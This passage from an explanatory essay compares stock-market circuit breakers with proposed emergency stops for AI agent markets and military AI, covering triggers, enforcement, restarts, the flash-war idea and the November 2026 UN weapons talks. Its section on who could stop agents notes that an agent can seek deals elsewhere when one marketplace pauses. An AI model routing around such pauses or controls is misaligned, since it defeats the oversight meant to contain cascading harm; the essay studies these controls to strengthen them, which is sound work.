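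A speed limit seems better suited to this race than a pause. A booking site could collect offers for ten minutes and settle them all at once, so an assistant would gain nothing by making a thousand offers a second. Tomašev and colleagues favour auctions, though mainly as a way to share resources fairly.

Researchers have proposed automatic stops for emergencies involving AI agents. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe the flash crash as a feedback loop between programs and suggest that regulators could require pauses in safety-critical areas. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) sets out a more detailed plan for circuit breakers in a market of AI agents.

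| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | The systems' behaviour passes set thresholds | A pause in their interactions, or a return to earlier strategies |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Signs of fraud, manipulation or risk to the whole system | Automated overseers freeze an agent or hold a transaction, and people review the hardest cases |
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | A jump in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, or rapid creation of new tools | Higher fees or rate limits for some agents, up to a pause in all non-essential activity |

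#### Who could stop the agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts agents by who governs them. A company that runs every agent in a system can stop them all, as CME can stop trading in the E-Mini. Organisations that share a marketplace can agree on common rules, as the stock exchanges did, although the SEC could hold the exchanges to their agreement. The open internet has no central authority. An agent whose marketplace has paused can look for a deal elsewhere, and an operator that pauses its own agents leaves the business to its rivals.

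Online marketplaces, payment companies and the firms that run the models could act as venues and refuse transactions during a stop. This would be much easier to enforce than requiring millions of users to slow down their own agents. To prevent dealings outside these venues, Tomašev and colleagues mention laws that would ban transactions with unregistered agents and let regulators revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules. Registration would work rather like membership of an exchange, but only in countries that passed such laws.

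#### Triggers, reversals and restarts

A 7% fall in the S&P 500 means the same thing to everyone, but agents that book hotels, order parts and write software have no common price. The number of transactions is a poor substitute because it would also jump for harmless reasons, such as concert tickets going on sale. High trading volume also misled the fund manager's program on May 6, 2010. Until agent markets have a record of ordinary and bad days, any threshold will be largely a guess, as the first US triggers were in 1988.

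Tomašev and colleagues propose holding a suspicious transaction before it is complete. This is better than cancelling it afterward, because nobody has relied on it yet. But a hold can still leave someone with a plan only partly carried out. If an assistant has paid for a flight and the system then freezes the hotel booking, the traveller is like the market makers who lost one side of a hedge in March 2020.

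The restart is the least developed part of these proposals. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes resuming full activity once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. That leaves the length of the stop open, whereas traders in US stocks know roughly how long a halt will last. If the theory of the magnet effect is right, an open-ended stop gives participants a stronger reason to act before it begins. AI agents also make many kinds of deals, so no single auction could settle everything that had piled up during the stop.

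Hammond and colleagues warn that many agents may run on a few similar models and so make the same mistakes. A pause in a stock helps when it gives buyers with a different opinion time to arrive. If nearly all the agents share one model, a pause may not bring in any that would act differently, and the same behaviour could resume when the pause ends. Hammond and colleagues suggest remedies that include a greater variety of models and limits on how often and how much agents can update what they have learned.

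### Armed forces and the "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked at the Pentagon, compares automated weapons with trading programs. According to a review of his book *Army of None* by AI and Faith, he sees both as operating at high speed against adversaries in complex settings that nobody controls.

Scharre argues that a military whose people approve every decision may lose to one whose machines decide faster, so each side comes under pressure to hand over more decisions. Rodriguez, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Scharre, quotes the former deputy defence secretary Bob Work, who asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines decided badly but faster. Once machines on both sides react to each other, a small incident could grow before anyone understood it, which Scharre calls a flash war. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), he noted that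 regulators had installed circuit breakers in stock markets but that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". In the interview, he raised a flash war only as a possibility.

Trading firms and armies face much the same pressure to keep up with rivals, and much the same danger that their programs will interact in ways nobody has tested. Rival armies can test less than rival trading firms can, because they keep their software secret and never run it together before a war. But the flash crash supports only part of the argument. The high-frequency traders did not start it, and the harm grew when programs withdrew, whereas in a military clash withdrawal would bring the fighting closer to an end. Many weapons also take minutes or hours to reach their targets, which leaves people some time to think, although cyberattacks and close-range drones may leave almost none.

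Another difference is that buyers and sellers both want the market to survive, and most of them lose little from a five-minute pause. In a war, a pause helps whichever side needs to regroup or has just struck, so the other side has good reason to refuse it.

#### A person as the circuit breaker

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. Defense One (2015) used this case to argue that keeping a person in the decision creates a "human circuit breaker". The comparison is loose because a market-wide halt stops every trader, while Petrov restrained only his own side. He could do so because waiting for more evidence seemed safer to him than acting on a doubtful alarm, but a commander who fears losing weapons to a first strike may judge differently.

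People also don't always intervene when they can. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. A minute may have been too short to find out whether the system was wrong.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that military AI systems should have circuit breakers modelled on those for single stocks. If each military built its own, they would be as uncoordinated as trading firms' own limits were in 2010. They could still prevent accidents like the one in 2003, which each military has its own reasons to avoid. They would help less in a crisis between two sides, because each would worry that the other had switched its breaker off.

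### What a joint stop between states would need

Of the five features behind a trading pause, states have at best weak versions:

| Feature of US trading pauses | Situation between states | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| One authority over all venues | None that can compel a major power | Agreements between two rivals |
| Enforcement by the venue | Each side controls its own weapons | Limits built into weapons, buffer zones with outside monitors |
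| Public trigger | Sensor data are secret and open to dispute | An event both sides can see, such as crossing an agreed line |
| Cancellation | Nobody can undo a strike | A delay before actions that can't be reversed |
| Rehearsed restart | Few joint rehearsals | Tested hotlines and regular meetings between the forces |

Enforcement is the hardest part of a trading pause to replace. An exchange can refuse a trade because every trade has to pass through a venue, but a military can attack without anyone's permission. The other side can't see a limit inside a weapon's software, and the weapon's owner can remove it overnight. Buffer zones are easier to check because monitors can see whether a drone has entered one, but the zones work better on land than in cyberspace.

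Because military actions cannot be cancelled afterward, a stop would also have to come earlier than it does in a market. Exchanges were able to cancel 20,000 trades on the evening of May 6, after prices had collapsed. An agreement between states would have to delay the first irreversible act, which is when militaries value speed most. Some also want a response that nobody can stop. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. A pause would have weakened its value as a deterrent.

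Rivals have still agreed on narrower measures. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they signed an agreement on incidents at sea, under which their navies followed common rules and met every year to discuss violations. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these measures required a referee, because each side expected to gain from the other's restraint and could respond in kind if that restraint ended. The hotline resembles the conference call on which CME learns of a market-wide halt, except that CME's rules then require it to stop futures trading, while a leader who answers the hotline has no such duty.

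### The UN decision of November 2026

The closest thing to common rules for automated weapons would come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its members ended a five-day conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that they decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The 128 countries will continue their talks until 2028, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

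A clear majority had supported a stronger proposal earlier in the week, to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who favours binding rules, describes how the text weakened:

| Stage of the talks | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out existing law |
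| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The United States and Russia had both pressed for weaker language, and Russia reportedly refused until the end to accept the word "negotiate". The convention works by consensus, so either country can also block binding rules later.

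Amendments to the limit up-limit down plan normally need unanimity too, but a large majority of the exchanges can take a disputed proposal to the SEC, whereas the majority in Geneva had no such body to turn to.

Even the stronger proposal would have been a different kind of rule from a trading pause. The drafts Løvold describes concern which weapons and uses are legal, and none of the wording he quotes would make opposing forces stop at the same time. Limits on what a machine may do without human approval could still slow both sides every day, as a speed limit does.

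Løvold argues that states serious about such limits will now have to pursue them outside the convention. A treaty among willing countries could go further and take effect sooner, but Russia and the United States would probably not sign it. Its members would then have to decide how much slower than those two countries they could safely be.
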